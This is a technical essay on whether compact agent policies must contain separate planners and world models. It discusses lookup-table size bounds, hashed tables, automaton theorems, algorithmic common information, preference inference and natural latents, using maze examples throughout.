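In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth argues that objections based on arbitrary environments are not enough to disprove his conjecture. A proof can use any mathematical framework that plausibly describes the real world, so a disproof has to rule out all of them. He compares the use of arbitrary environments to "proving" that learning is impossible because some very general class of functions would take exponentially many examples to learn.

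He points out that the real world has a good deal of structure. Causes act through space and time, information travels at a finite speed, and the laws of physics are the same everywhere. A convincing disproof would have to work even in a world like that.

A ring of 400 lamps shows how much difference such structure makes. At each tick, every lamp switches on or off depending on the current state of the lamps. If any rule is possible, the table of next states has 2^400 rows of 400 bits each. If each lamp responds only to itself and its two neighbours, there are eight cases per lamp, so the rules take 3,200 bits. If all the lamps also follow the same rule, eight bits are enough, and anyone who knows the rule for one part of the ring knows it for the rest. Locality and uniform laws can therefore make a world model extremely short.

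Wentworth is right that the coin-flip environment doesn't refute his conjecture about the real world, but he also concedes in his reply that the conjecture depends on what the world is like. Anyone proving it has to state which features of the world the proof uses. The features he lists mostly make prediction easier and don't guarantee that choosing actions requires a planner. For example, Feng and Zhong's circuit game also has simple local rules, and a player can win it by working through the gates in a suitable order.

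### Simple environments without planners

A planner can make a policy longer even when the environments are compressible. Suppose there are 100 environments, each with a million numbered situations. In one, the correct action is left for even numbers and right for odd ones. In another, it is left for multiples of seven and right for all other numbers. If every environment has a rule like these that takes 50 bits, a policy can store all the rules in 5,000 bits, while a table listing the action for every situation would take 100 million. A world model would need the same rules to predict which action is rewarded, and the planner would take additional bits.

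These environments meet every criterion for simplicity described above. Each has a very short description, a learner could find its rule from a few examples, and a small policy can act perfectly in all of them. The policy might reuse small pieces, such as a test for divisibility, but it does not need to work out the consequences of its actions.

A planner saves space here only if the goals vary, the effects of actions follow the same rules whatever the goal, and no simpler rule for choosing actions works for all the goals. The first two conditions hold, for example, when the goals are different exits of a single maze.

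*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post, calls the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting because we need systems that do well in almost all environments, not in every one. But what counts as "almost all" depends on how the environments are weighted. If they all count equally, almost all of them are as patternless as coin flips. If simpler ones count for more, the environments with 50-bit rules may outweigh mazes, since their descriptions are shorter. A defender of the compression argument therefore needs a distribution that gives enough weight to tasks with shared effects and changing goals, and weighting by simplicity alone doesn't provide one.

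## What a size limit alone rules out

Some results use only a policy's size and the number of situations it handles correctly, without assuming which environments are likely. They rule out one kind of policy, the lookup table. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Alfred Harwood (2025) works out how large such a table has to be.

He imagines a black box that takes in and returns strings and seems to compute some function f, such as adding one to a number. The box might contain either a program for f or a list of inputs and outputs. Like the two robots in the maze, the two boxes can pass the same tests. But if we also know the length of what the box contains, we can sometimes rule out the list. A list needs an entry for every input it covers, while a program that adds one stays the same length however many numbers we test it on.

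### The smallest possible table

Harwood calls a program a lookup table if it stores a representation of each input and output and searches through them for the input it receives. A table that stores 100 inputs and 100 outputs in full, at a billion bits each, would take 200 billion bits. The table can be far smaller if it stores short codewords and the program translates between the codewords and the full strings. Harwood leaves out the length of the translating and searching code, so his result is a lower bound on the program's length.

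The codewords can't all be very short, because the program has to know where each one ends. Their lengths l₁, l₂, … must therefore satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality:

2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … ≤ 1.

Four two-bit codewords use up this allowance exactly. A one-bit codeword would use half of it, so the other strings would need longer codewords.

Suppose the table has m entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, and string i appears nᵢ times. The table then takes n₁l₁ + n₂l₂ + … bits. This total is smallest when each string's share of the allowance matches its share of the entries, so that 2^(−lᵢ) = nᵢ/m, or lᵢ = log₂(m/nᵢ). The smallest table therefore takes

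n₁ log₂(m/n₁) + n₂ log₂(m/n₂) + … bits.

If the N inputs and N outputs are all different, then m = 2N and every nᵢ is 1, so the table takes at least 2N log₂(2N) bits. For example, four pairs contain eight strings, which need three bits each, or 24 bits in total.

Harwood applies this to a box of one million bits that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of its input. The bound reaches one million bits at about 31,400 pairs. If the box gives the correct output for more pairs than that, and all the strings are different, it can't be a lookup table in his sense. For a network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each, the threshold is about 2 × 10^11 pairs.

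A lookup table takes fewer bits when its outputs repeat. If half the answers are yes and half are no, each answer takes only two bits, and a million-bit program has to answer about 53,500 inputs before we can rule out a table. Harwood therefore recommends testing inputs that should produce many different outputs.

In practice, a much shorter test can be convincing. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, and a million-bit table covers at most 31,400 of them and fails on the rest. The chance that it answers ten randomly chosen inputs correctly is at most about one in 10^15. This assumes the table fails on every input it doesn't contain, but a table for a maze could return "north" for all of those and often be right.

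Philosophers have used a similar argument about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Some had objected that a machine could pass by storing a reply to every possible conversation up to some length. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Stuart Shieber argued that the laws of physics would limit such a machine to passing tests of no more than a few seconds, a result he summarised in *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015).

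A lookup table for a policy that responds to its whole history grows in the same way. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* points out that the table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. With two possible observations per step, there are about a trillion sequences after 40 steps.

### Tables that don't store their inputs

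Harwood's definition of a lookup table excludes the list of moves for the 20-by-20 maze, because the list doesn't store the squares and exits. These only determine where to look in the list. If the four directions are equally common, his formula gives a bound of about 3.4 million bits for the 159,600 situations, but the list takes only 319,200. A million-bit box that always gave the right move would be far below this bound but could still contain the list.

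The list works because squares and exits are numbered. Hashing allows the same saving for any kind of input, such as names or photographs. A hash function turns each input into a random-looking number, which the program can use to choose which stored bits to read.

*What if we tried Less Power?* (2023) illustrates the task with first names. Suppose a program must return 0 for John, 1 for Mary and 1 for Anna. It stores three bits, z₁, z₂ and z₃. The hash of each name selects some of these bits, and the program returns 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even. If John selects z₁ and z₃, Mary selects z₂, and Anna selects z₁ and z₂, then storing 0, 1, 0 gives the right answer for all three. Solving three equations in three unknowns gives these bits. The program does not contain the names, and it will return an arbitrary answer for any other name, such as Peter.

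The same method works for millions of inputs. According to *Learned Static Function Data Structures* (Hermann, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025), n random equations in n stored bits have a solution about 29% of the time, and practical versions use slightly more than n bits. Such a structure can label web addresses as good, AI-generated junk or phishing with fewer than two bits per address, however long the addresses are. If 95% are good, 4% are junk and 1% are phishing, a compressed version can use about 0.32 bits per address. *ε-Cost Sharding* (2025) covers building such structures for trillions of inputs.

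In general, storing v-bit answers for n inputs takes at least nv bits, as *Static Retrieval Revisited* (Hu, Kuszmaul and colleagues, 2025) explains. Retrieving long answers very quickly takes somewhat more space, but an older method does it with about 1.44 extra bits per input, so a table of this kind can be both compact and fast.

This changes Harwood's thresholds. A million-bit program can store nearly a million unrelated yes-or-no answers, about 19 times as many as his formula allows. If all the outputs are different, it can store only about twice as many as the formula allows, because each output still needs its own codeword.

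When a reader raised hashing in the comments on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, Harwood replied that he had meant programs that are "just" a lookup table, and that a program below his bound must contain some feature that captures something nontrivial about f. The hashed table is a counterexample to the second claim when f has a finite number of inputs. Its hash function is random and unrelated to f, yet the whole program can be much shorter than his bound.

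The same reader suggested counting only the different outputs, and Harwood agreed that this would limit programs that use a table at any stage. It gives almost no limit for policies, because a policy for the maze can output only four moves, however many situations it handles.

A more useful bound is the total number of bits in the answers. Because few strings have short programs, most ways of assigning v-bit answers to n inputs need a program of about nv bits. In the maze, this lowers the threshold from 3.4 million bits to 319,200. A shorter program that always gives the right move must use a pattern in the moves.

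### Between a table and a computation

Another commenter thought Harwood's distinction somewhat arbitrary, because programs form a spectrum. One program might divide its input by some number and look up the remainder in a table. Another might only be able to check answers, not calculate them, so it tries every possible answer until one passes. The commenter wasn't sure whether to call this computing the function or looking it up. By Vendrov's definition it is a search, because it evaluates many candidates.

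Harwood accepts that there are hybrids of lookup tables and computation but thinks the distinction is still meaningful. In a lookup table, even a compressed one, we can point to the row for each input. Suppose a function f takes the last digit of a whole number and squares it. A program could extract the digit and then look up its square in a table with ten rows. Harwood counts this as actually computing f, because the program works for every whole number and the first step captures something important about f. He admits that his criteria are "slightly arbitrary".

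Hermann and colleagues built hybrids that are harder to classify. A machine learning model estimates the probability of each possible answer for each input, and a second structure, built by hashing, stores the information needed to correct the model. As in Goldblum and colleagues' compression of real labels, the total length is the length of the model plus the length of the corrections, and better predictions need shorter corrections.

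On a collection of web addresses with roughly equal numbers of good and phishing sites, the hybrid took 0.053 bits per address. Any structure that ignored the connection between addresses and labels would have needed at least 0.99. The hybrid is about 19 times smaller than that, so it does exploit a pattern, but the pattern may be just a set of clues, such as misspelled names. Hermann and colleagues consider some overfitting desirable, since the structure only has to answer for the addresses in its collection and the model doesn't have to work on new ones. They suggest that the same method could compress tables of chess endgames.

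One of Harwood's critics doubted that the distinction between tables and computation matters much. He thought that knowing which algorithm a black box uses is almost always more important for predicting what it will do. Harwood agreed that there are many more kinds of program than these two, but he cares about tables because they eventually fail. If there are more possible inputs than a table can hold, it must give a wrong answer or no answer for some of them, even if it has passed every test so far, while a system that computes the function will keep working.

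### Success in a growing environment

This suggests another way to exclude tables, which *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* also mentions. We can require the policy to keep succeeding as the environments grow, instead of limiting its length to a particular number of bits. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, which Winter Cross presented in 2026 as a fellow of the research programme Dovetail, turns this idea into a theorem.

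The theorem concerns a sequence of finite environments, each with a finite set of goals. Each environment contains all the states, transitions and goals of the one before. A policy's performance in an environment is its probability of success summed over every pair of starting state and goal. One policy is more robust than another if its performance grows faster, ignoring constant factors. For example, n² counts as faster growth than n, but 2n does not.

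The policy must be a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It receives its goal and the history so far as a string of symbols. Each symbol moves it from one internal state to another, and its state at the end of the string determines its action. The number of states stays the same however long the string is.

A lookup table policy in this setting has a finite list of inputs and takes one default action for everything else. The proof compares such policies with constant-action policies, which always do the same thing:

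1. Every input includes the starting state and the goal, so a finite table can mention only finitely many combinations of the two. For all other combinations, the policy takes its default action throughout. Its performance can therefore exceed that of the matching constant-action policy by at most a fixed amount, however large the environment becomes.
2. If a policy's performance grows faster than that of every constant-action policy, it isn't a lookup table policy. There are infinitely many inputs and finitely many actions, so at least two actions must each follow from infinitely many inputs.
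3. Among the infinitely many inputs that lead to one of these actions, some are longer than the number of internal states. While reading such an input, the automaton has to return to a state it has already visited. It therefore goes round a loop before it reaches the action, and the same holds for the other action.

The post concludes that the automaton must contain at least two distinct loops, one for each action. These may be two ways of using one larger loop, since the post's own examples include a loop through more than one state. For example, an automaton with two states, labelled "left" and "right", could switch between them with every symbol. Its single loop leads to either action, depending on where the input ends. A table policy needs only the loop at its default action.

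As an example of the growth condition, suppose environment n contains separate square grids without internal walls, with widths from 1 to n. The goal is to reach an exit square. A policy that always moves north succeeds only if the exit is directly north of the start. This happens in 450 of the 9,900 combinations of start and exit in the 10-by-10 grid, and in 495,000 of about 100 million in the 100-by-100 grid. The number of combinations solved by a policy that always reaches the exit therefore grows faster than the number solved by any constant-action policy, so the theorem applies to the policy that always reaches the exit.

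The condition can also fail for a perfect policy. In a set of corridors, each with an exit at one end or the other, "always go left" succeeds half the time at every length. A policy that always succeeds does only twice as well, so its performance grows no faster and the theorem doesn't apply.

An automaton with nine states can solve all the open grids, whatever their size, if its input gives the positions of the walker and the exit in binary, with matching digits side by side and the most significant digits first. Its state records whether the exit is north of, south of or in the same row as the walker, and whether it is east of, west of or in the same column. While the digits agree, the automaton stays in the same state, which is a loop. After the last digits, it moves north or south if the rows differ, and otherwise east or west. This policy has no planner, because "move towards the exit"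 is a heuristic and the loops only compare long numbers.

The example also depends on a convenient input encoding. The theorem allows any encoding that gives different inputs different strings, so the encoding could do much of the computation needed to choose a move. If each string ended with the correct move, the automaton would only have to read it.

The post describes the loops as "a long way from what we would need to call a policy an agent". It interprets them as a sign that the policy exploits a pattern in how actions interact with goals, which points only vaguely towards agent structure. A similar result holds for pushdown automata, which also have a memory stack. The post suggests extending the proof to Turing machines, or adding assumptions about the environments that might force a policy to contain a world model or a search process. The theorems on world models add assumptions of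 this kind, such as success at a wide range of goals.

### The policies that remain

Harwood calls his result a "very weak" selection theorem. A selection theorem lets us infer something about a system's structure from the behaviour it was selected for. A program below his bound might compute a different function that agrees with f on every input in the test.

In the 20-by-20 maze, a limit of 100,000 bits rules out the full list of moves. It allows the map with the route-finder, which takes 2,760 bits, but it also allows the signposts, which take 34,600. A limit of 10,000 bits would rule out the signposts too, but we can choose that limit only because we know how many bits they take in this maze. For most tasks, nobody knows the length of the shortest set of heuristics that would work.

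Large networks can store many heuristics. A trillion parameters of 16 bits each could hold a billion separate rules of 16,000 bits, or about 2,000 characters of program text. If each rule handled a million situations, the network could act correctly in 10^15 of them, about 5,000 times Harwood's threshold for a network of that size. The compression argument depends on a planner being shorter than those billion rules, which neither the counting bound nor the automaton theorem establishes.

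## Whether shared information must sit in separate parts

A size limit can force a policy to exploit what its tasks have in common. The compression argument works only if the policy also keeps that shared information in separate parts, a planner and a world model. Algorithmic information theory has a measure of how much information two objects share, but mathematicians in the field have found objects that share a lot of information without having any common part.

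The measure is algorithmic mutual information. For two strings x and y, it is

I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y),

where K(x,y) is the length of the shortest program that prints both. It is the number of bits we save by describing x and y together instead of separately. Apart from an error that grows only with the logarithm of their length, it is also the number of bits we save on y if we already have x.

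In a loop-free maze 200 squares wide, the best policy for reaching a given exit takes 79,998 bits when written as a list of moves. A program that contains the map, a route-finder and the names of two exits can print the lists for both. The program takes about 81,600 bits, roughly half the combined length of the two lists.

In this example, the policies share the map. The maze has 39,999 openings, and each list has 39,999 moves, one through each opening, so either list is enough to redraw the whole map. Each policy amounts to the map plus the name of an exit, so I(policy 1 : policy 2) equals K(map) to within the length of some short programs.

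A high value of I means that a joint description of the two policies is shorter than two separate ones. In the maze, we can also extract the map from either policy, but the definition of I doesn't guarantee this.

### A point and a line

*Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (Shen, 2011) points out that two overlapping pieces of a random string have a common part. If x is the first 600 of 1,000 random bits and y is the last 600, they share the middle 200 bits. Their mutual information I(x:y) is therefore about 200 bits, and a short program can copy the shared bits out of either piece. In general, a string z represents the common information if z is about I(x:y) bits long and short programs can produce it from x alone and from y alone.

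Muchnik (1998), in *On common information*, credits his father with asking whether such a string always exists. Péter Gács and János Körner showed in 1973 that it doesn't. Their theorem applies to long records, such as those of two weather stations that each report rain on half of all days and agree on 90% of days. If the weather on one day has no effect on the next, their records share about 531 bits over 1,000 days. Suppose the staff at each station see only their own record and try to write down the same string as the staff at the other. As the records get longer, the number of bits per day they can extract approaches zero. Makarychev and Makarychev (2012), in *Chain Independence and Common Information*, show that the exception is when the possible pairs of readings fall into separate blocks. For example, if both stations also recorded each day's lottery number, the staff could agree on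 those numbers.

A geometric example helps show why. A field is a number system in which we can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and some fields have only finitely many numbers. In a field with 2^100 numbers, each number takes 100 bits. If we choose three of them at random, a, b and u, and calculate v = au + b, then (a, b) describes a line and (u, v) is a point on it. The line and the point each take 200 bits, but together they take only 300, because v follows from the other three numbers. They therefore share 100 bits.

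None of the four numbers is the shared part. The point doesn't determine the slope a, because lines of every slope pass through it, and the line doesn't determine u, because it has a point for every value of u. Chernov, Muchnik and colleagues, in *Upper semi-lattice of binary strings*, prove that no other string will do either. For every string z,

K(z) ≤ 2K(z|line) + 2K(z|point) + a term that grows like the logarithm of 100.

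If three extra bits are enough to produce z from the line, and three are enough to produce it from the point, then z has at most 12 bits plus the logarithmic term. That term includes an unknown constant, so the figures for 100-bit numbers are only a guide, though they become more reliable as the field grows.

The proof uses the fact that two lines cross at most once:

1. Suppose a 100-bit string z were simple given the line and simple given the point. Anyone who had z would need only 100 more bits to find the line, so about 2^100 lines would remain possible. About 2^100 points would remain possible too.
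2. Because two lines have at most one point in common, M lines and M points can form only about M√M pairs in which the point is on the line. For M = 2^100, this is 2^150 pairs.
3. We could therefore describe the line and the point together with z and a 150-bit number that picks out the pair, which makes 250 bits. But the pair takes 300 bits, so z cannot exist.

The shared fraction can be much larger than half. Chernov and colleagues also consider random pairs of orthogonal nine-dimensional subspaces of a 19-dimensional space over a finite field. If each element of the field takes n bits, each subspace takes about 90n bits and the two share about 81n. Yet when n is large, any string that is simple given each subspace separately is itself simple.

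These pairs are not rare. *Common information revisited* (Razenshteyn, 2011) mentions many others that Muchnik and Andrei Romashchenko found. Muchnik also proved that every sufficiently complex string x has a partner of about the same complexity that shares about half of its information with x, although no string represents what they share. This applies to every sufficiently complex policy written out as a string, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the partner is a good policy for a task anyone would care about.

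We can turn the line and the point into two tasks, each with 200 situations, by letting the bits of the line determine the correct actions in one task and the bits of the point determine them in the other. A compact policy can handle both tasks with 300 bits of data by storing a, b and u and calculating v when it needs it. It uses a and b in both tasks, but they are the entire 200-bit solution to the line task, and u adds 100 bits for the point task. The policy gets the full benefit of compression without any 100-bit component that holds just what the tasks share.

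The example therefore shows that we can't infer that policies contain a common part from the fact that they share many bits. It doesn't show that policies for realistic tasks resemble points and lines. The maze policies don't, because the same map determines all of them and we can recover the map from each.

### The layout of a short program

Even when a common part exists, a short policy need not store it separately. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program, however that program is organised. Suppose a policy stores the 760-bit map of the 20-by-20 maze and then the 2,000-bit route-finder. A fixed cipher could instead mix all 2,760 bits so that every stored bit depends on both. The policy would then need a decoder, which might add a few hundred bits.

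The unmixed version is a few hundred bits shorter, so a strict preference for short programs would still select it. But changing the programming language can alter a program's length by far more than that, and the mixed version might be shorter in a language with the cipher built in. Description length alone therefore provides only weak support for separate storage.

The cipher hides the map and the route-finder only in storage, because the policy has to decode both into working memory when it runs. But the shortest program might not keep them apart there either. Wentworth's test for a planner requires it to exchange only a goal and a plan with the rest of the system. A programmer who cares only about length would break that boundary to save code, for example by letting the route-finder use a number that the map's code happened to leave in memory. Compactness favors writing a procedure once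 and calling it from several places, but it gives no reason to limit what the procedure exchanges with other code.

### Flint's interleaved planner

In a comment on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Alex Flint proposed the system described earlier, which plans without ever storing a world model that represents its overall beliefs. His proposal is for the case where modelling and planning are both some kind of gradient descent.

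Suppose a walker has to choose between a left and a right corridor, and the plan is a single number, the probability of going left. The walker's observations support three maps with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the left corridor leads to the exit only on the first. At each step, the system draws some of the maps at random and, for each one, moves the plan slightly towards the corridor that leads to the exit, moving it further for maps that fit the observations better. On average, the moves towards left outweigh the moves towards right by 0.6 to 0.4, so the plan settles on going left. The system never calculates or stores the 60% probability that left is correct.

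The extra computation that Flint conceded can be large, because the system scores the maps again at every step. If planning takes 1,000 steps and the system scores 100 maps at each step, it calculates 100,000 scores. If there are 500 possible maps, a system that stores the scores needs to calculate only 500.

In a later reply, Flint argued more strongly that the best agents cannot be those that neatly separate modelling from planning, because each has an equally good counterpart that does not. The counterpart eventually reaches an equally good plan but takes longer, so it is worse if speed counts. Flint allowed for this in his original comment, where he said it would be very interesting to show that the most efficient version necessarily separates modelling from planning.

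Another reader asked whether the system must still do its modelling independently of its planning. This concern has some merit because, although the system stores no belief about the world, it has separate steps for scoring maps and adjusting the plan. Flint suspected that he could mix these steps further, but he did not give a construction.

He also described a case in which separation arises because it saves time. A computer sends out simple robots every day to collect a resource. Each evening it picks the robots that did best and builds the next day's robots to resemble them. The robots have no world model or planner, and it is hard to identify either in the system as a whole. To speed up progress, the designers add cameras. The computer uses the recordings to train a predictor of how well any robot policy would do, then searches for policies with good predicted results. The predictor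 is clearly a world model, and the search is clearly a planner.

Flint thought that human engineers may simply have settled on this arrangement, and that natural processes might organise information differently. Still, his examples suggest that limited computation affects the two parts in different ways. Vendrov argued that a system with little computation can make few comparisons between candidates. But limited computation can also be a reason to keep a stored world model, because the system then doesn't have to repeat the work of modelling.

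### One walker with five sets of motives

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the related problem of whether an observer who has seen everything a person does could work out what the person wants. They describe the person by a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy. Their planner can be any function that does this, even one that ignores the reward, so the term is broader here than elsewhere in this report.

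Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. These five all describe a walker who takes the direct route to the exit of a maze:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Makes the total reward as high as possible | −1 for every step before the exit |
| Makes the total reward as low as possible | +1 for every step before the exit |
| Ignores the reward and follows a fixed list of moves | 0 for everything |
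| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move on the list, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move on the list, 0 for any other |

In the top row, the walker wants to leave the maze and is good at it. In the second row, the walker wants to stay and is as bad as possible at staying. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate. For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy.

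The sensible pair is not necessarily the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs have descriptions within a small constant of the shortest possible length. Given a program for any pair that fits, we can run its planner on its reward to get the policy, then add a short instruction that defines a planner that outputs this policy whatever the reward. The other two degenerate pairs need similarly short additions. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds only a few bits, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's reward function from its opposite.

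Penalizing running time doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs of planner and reward. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the planner that ignores rewards does just as well under Levin's measure, and under a stricter measure that adds the full number of steps to the program length, because it takes barely longer to run than the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't rule these pairs out either, because one of the two is trivial in each pair.

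They also conjecture that, for humans, the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give a plausible argument for this. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of those people has to specify the size of the error for each product, while a degenerate account treats whatever they paid as what they wanted.

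A policy that accepts many goals is harder to describe in a degenerate way. If the same walker goes to whichever exit we name, its behaviour changes with the input, so a planner that ignores its input can't explain it. The two degenerate pairs based on immediate reward still work, but they need a program that takes the name of an exit and works out which moves to reward. That program has to find the route, so the route-finder has moved from the "planner" into the part that reads the goal. The total length is about the same, and the policy contains a route-finder under either description.

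This is why the theorem does little to undermine claims about a system's internal parts. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof builds the degenerate pairs out of other pairs, so a program for a degenerate pair may well contain the sensible planner as a subroutine. The theorem limits what an observer can infer from behaviour, even if the observer prefers simple explanations, but not what someone can find by examining the mechanism.

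They give an example of this themselves. Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call his bet. If she wants his money, her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. If she wants to flatter him by letting him win, her algorithm estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both algorithms make the same decision in this hand, but we can tell her motive by reading the one she uses.

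The inspection works only if we know what the quantities in the algorithm stand for. In a human-written program, we can usually learn this from the variable names. In a brain or a trained network, we might find a part that computes a number for each square of a maze without knowing whether the number is a distance the system tries to reduce or a value it tries to raise. The answer hardly affects the compression argument, because the system contains a planner either way, but it matters to anyone who wants to know the system's goal.

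### Changing goals and expensive connections

Some other pressure may guarantee separate parts, even if compactness and good behaviour do not. Biologists have looked for such a pressure because living things contain many modules, yet evolution has no obvious reason to favour modular designs.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed in 2005 that the cause is a particular kind of change in the environment. They simulated the evolution of small logic circuits with four inputs, x, y, z and w. One goal was to compute

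(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w),

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The other goal replaced AND with OR. The two goals require different outputs for eight of the 16 possible inputs, but both need the same two XOR calculations. With a fixed goal, evolution usually produced tangled circuits that worked. When the goal switched back and forth every 20 generations, it produced circuits with separate parts for the two XORs, which could adapt to the other goal after a few changes.

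In Kashtan and Alon's experiment, the pressure toward modules comes from the need to change quickly. A circuit without separate modules may be just as short and accurate, but changing its last step is likely to disturb the rest. Kashtan and Alon chose goals that combined the same subproblems, so the experiment is evidence that circuits can come to match the structure of their goals. It gives no reason to expect modules when goals change in unrelated ways.

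Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson showed in 2013 that modules can also evolve while the goal stays the same. Their networks had to recognise patterns on a simulated retina with eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. The researchers selected some populations for accuracy alone and others for both accuracy and low connection costs. The second group evolved significantly more modular networks, which also adapted faster to new tasks.

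This result may be more useful to defenders of the compression argument, because connections take up space in a description. Musat's work on looped networks showed that most of the bits in a sparse network specify which connection each weight belongs to. A preference for short descriptions could therefore penalise connections and so indirectly favour modules. However, this depends on training having that preference, which Vendrov doubts.

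Both experiments used simulated evolution on tiny networks, and their designers picked problems that divide neatly into halves. The modules computed an XOR or recognised a pattern on one side of the retina. Neither experiment tested whether a planner would separate from a world model.

### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give conditions for isolating what two things share. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations but that is not directly observed, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose two learners make identical predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one learner can be sure that its variable is a function of whatever variable the other uses.

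They call a variable a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know the variable, the observations are independent of one another, so the variable accounts for everything they share.
- Redundancy: each observation is enough by itself to determine the variable.

One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, so we can measure it in either. Once we know it, the detailed motion of the molecules in one portion gives us no further information about the other.

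The main theorem is that any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. With two observations, the mediating variable must contain everything they share, and this includes the redundant variable because each observation determines it. Two natural latents for the same observations therefore always determine each other. If one learner uses a natural latent and the other learner's variable satisfies mediation, that variable must contain the natural latent.

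The redundancy condition is necessary for this guarantee. The other learner could use the first observation as its latent variable, since that observation trivially accounts for everything it shares with the second. It could also use the second observation. A variable that is a function of whichever latent variable the other learner uses must therefore be a function of each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

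The theorems also hold approximately. Wentworth and Lorell describe someone who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with the same coin. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the result of one batch nearly always predicts the result of the other, with an average remaining uncertainty of about 0.06 bits. The more common side is therefore almost redundant. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, and the theorem implies that it almost determines which side is more common.

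Neither the more common side nor the exact bias is quite a natural latent. The two batches share almost four bits of information, and the more common side accounts for only one of them. The exact bias accounts for all four, but a single batch isn't enough to determine it. An intermediate variable, such as the bias rounded to the nearest few per cent, comes closer to meeting both conditions.

The maze policies satisfy redundancy and mediation exactly. Suppose someone draws a random maze, picks two exits independently, and gives us the list of moves for each. We can redraw the map from either list, so the map satisfies redundancy. Once we know the map, each list depends only on its own exit, so the map also satisfies mediation. Any variable that explains why the two lists resemble each other must therefore determine the map.

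The random point and line have no exact natural latent. Such a latent would be a feature that we could calculate from the point alone and also from the line alone, so every point would have the same value of the feature as all the lines through it. Because lines connect every point to every other, the feature would have the same value everywhere and could not explain the information they share. Natural latents therefore pick out the cases in which shared information takes the form of a common part, and they exclude this counterexample to the general argument.

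They still don't guarantee a separate module. "Determines" means only that we could calculate the map from the other variable. The other learner could use the first list of moves as its latent variable, and we could calculate the map from that list even though no part of the list is the map. Wentworth's own standard would presumably require more, because he doesn't think it's enough to show that a system behaves as if it had certain parts.

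The conditions also apply more naturally to world models than to planners. The map is uncertain until we have seen some moves, and learning it explains why two policies agree. A route-finder that is the same in every maze is not uncertain, so it cannot explain any of the dependence between the policies. Like any constant, it would satisfy the redundancy condition whether or not the policies used it.

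## Which collections of tasks make reuse pay

The form of the distribution over environments determines which parts a compact policy can reuse, unless all environments are weighted equally, as in the no-free-lunch theorems.

We compare four collections of 100 tasks each. Every task has 399 situations, with four possible moves in each, so separate tables of moves take 100 × 399 × 2 = 79,800 bits per collection. The alternative is one 2,000-bit planner plus whatever models it needs.

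| Collection | Separate tables | One planner plus models | What helps to shorten the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stored maze with 100 exits | 79,800 | 3,760 | Shared map and planner |
| 100 stored mazes with the same exit | 79,800 | 78,109 | Almost nothing |
| 100 mazes drawn in the input | 79,800 | 2,100 | Planner and the rules for reading a drawing |
| 100 unrelated sets of coin flips | 79,800 | 81,900 | Nothing |

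As before, a map takes 760 bits, the name of an exit takes 9 and the glue takes 100. For the coin flips, the model is as long as the tables.

### One environment with many goals

A single maze with many exits is the best case for reusing both the planner and the world model, because every route depends on the same walls. In such cases, reuse can also reduce the amount of training data a system needs. *World Action Planner* (2026), a paper on robot control, compares two learners that each get K training episodes, spread over many tasks with the same dynamics. One explores, estimates the dynamics and then plans, while the other imitates an expert's actions.

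The planner's shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√K, regardless of the number of tasks. For any imitation learner, there is a set of tasks on which the average shortfall is at least proportional to the number of tasks divided by K, up to a maximum. In a maze, discovering a wall helps the planner find routes to every exit, while a demonstrated move helps an imitation learner reach only one exit.

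The theorem does not guarantee that planning has an advantage when there are few tasks and very many episodes, because 1/K shrinks faster than 1/√K. It also compares a system built to plan with one built to imitate, so it does not show which method a network would learn if it could use either.

### Many environments with one goal

If the policy has to store 100 different mazes and head for the same corner in each, the planner saves only about 1,700 bits, and only because the tables of moves are encoded wastefully. They use two bits for every move, although some directions at the edge of the grid lead nowhere. Excluding those directions reduces each table to about 765 bits, or 76,500 for all of them, which is less than the maps and the planner take. A table of moves towards one exit already determines the whole map, so storing the map instead saves no bits.

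A planner saves bits here if each environment takes far fewer bits to describe than its policy. Suppose each grid is open except for five walls. Naming their positions takes about 50 bits, so three grids are enough for the planner to save at least as many bits as it takes to encode. But a heuristic such as "head for the exit and sidestep any wall" would probably take even fewer bits.

Sharing a model also saves bits if the environments are variations on one original. If each of the 100 mazes differs from the original by one moved wall, the policy can store one map and describe each change in about 18 bits. The map, the changes and the planner together take about 4,700 bits. The policy could instead store one list of moves and correct it for each maze, at about 11 bits per changed move. If a moved wall changes ten moves on average, the list and its corrections take about 11,800 bits.

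### Environments described in the input

When the mazes are drawn in the input, the same 2,100 bits are enough for any number of them. The main alternatives to the planner are then general heuristics such as the left-hand rule.

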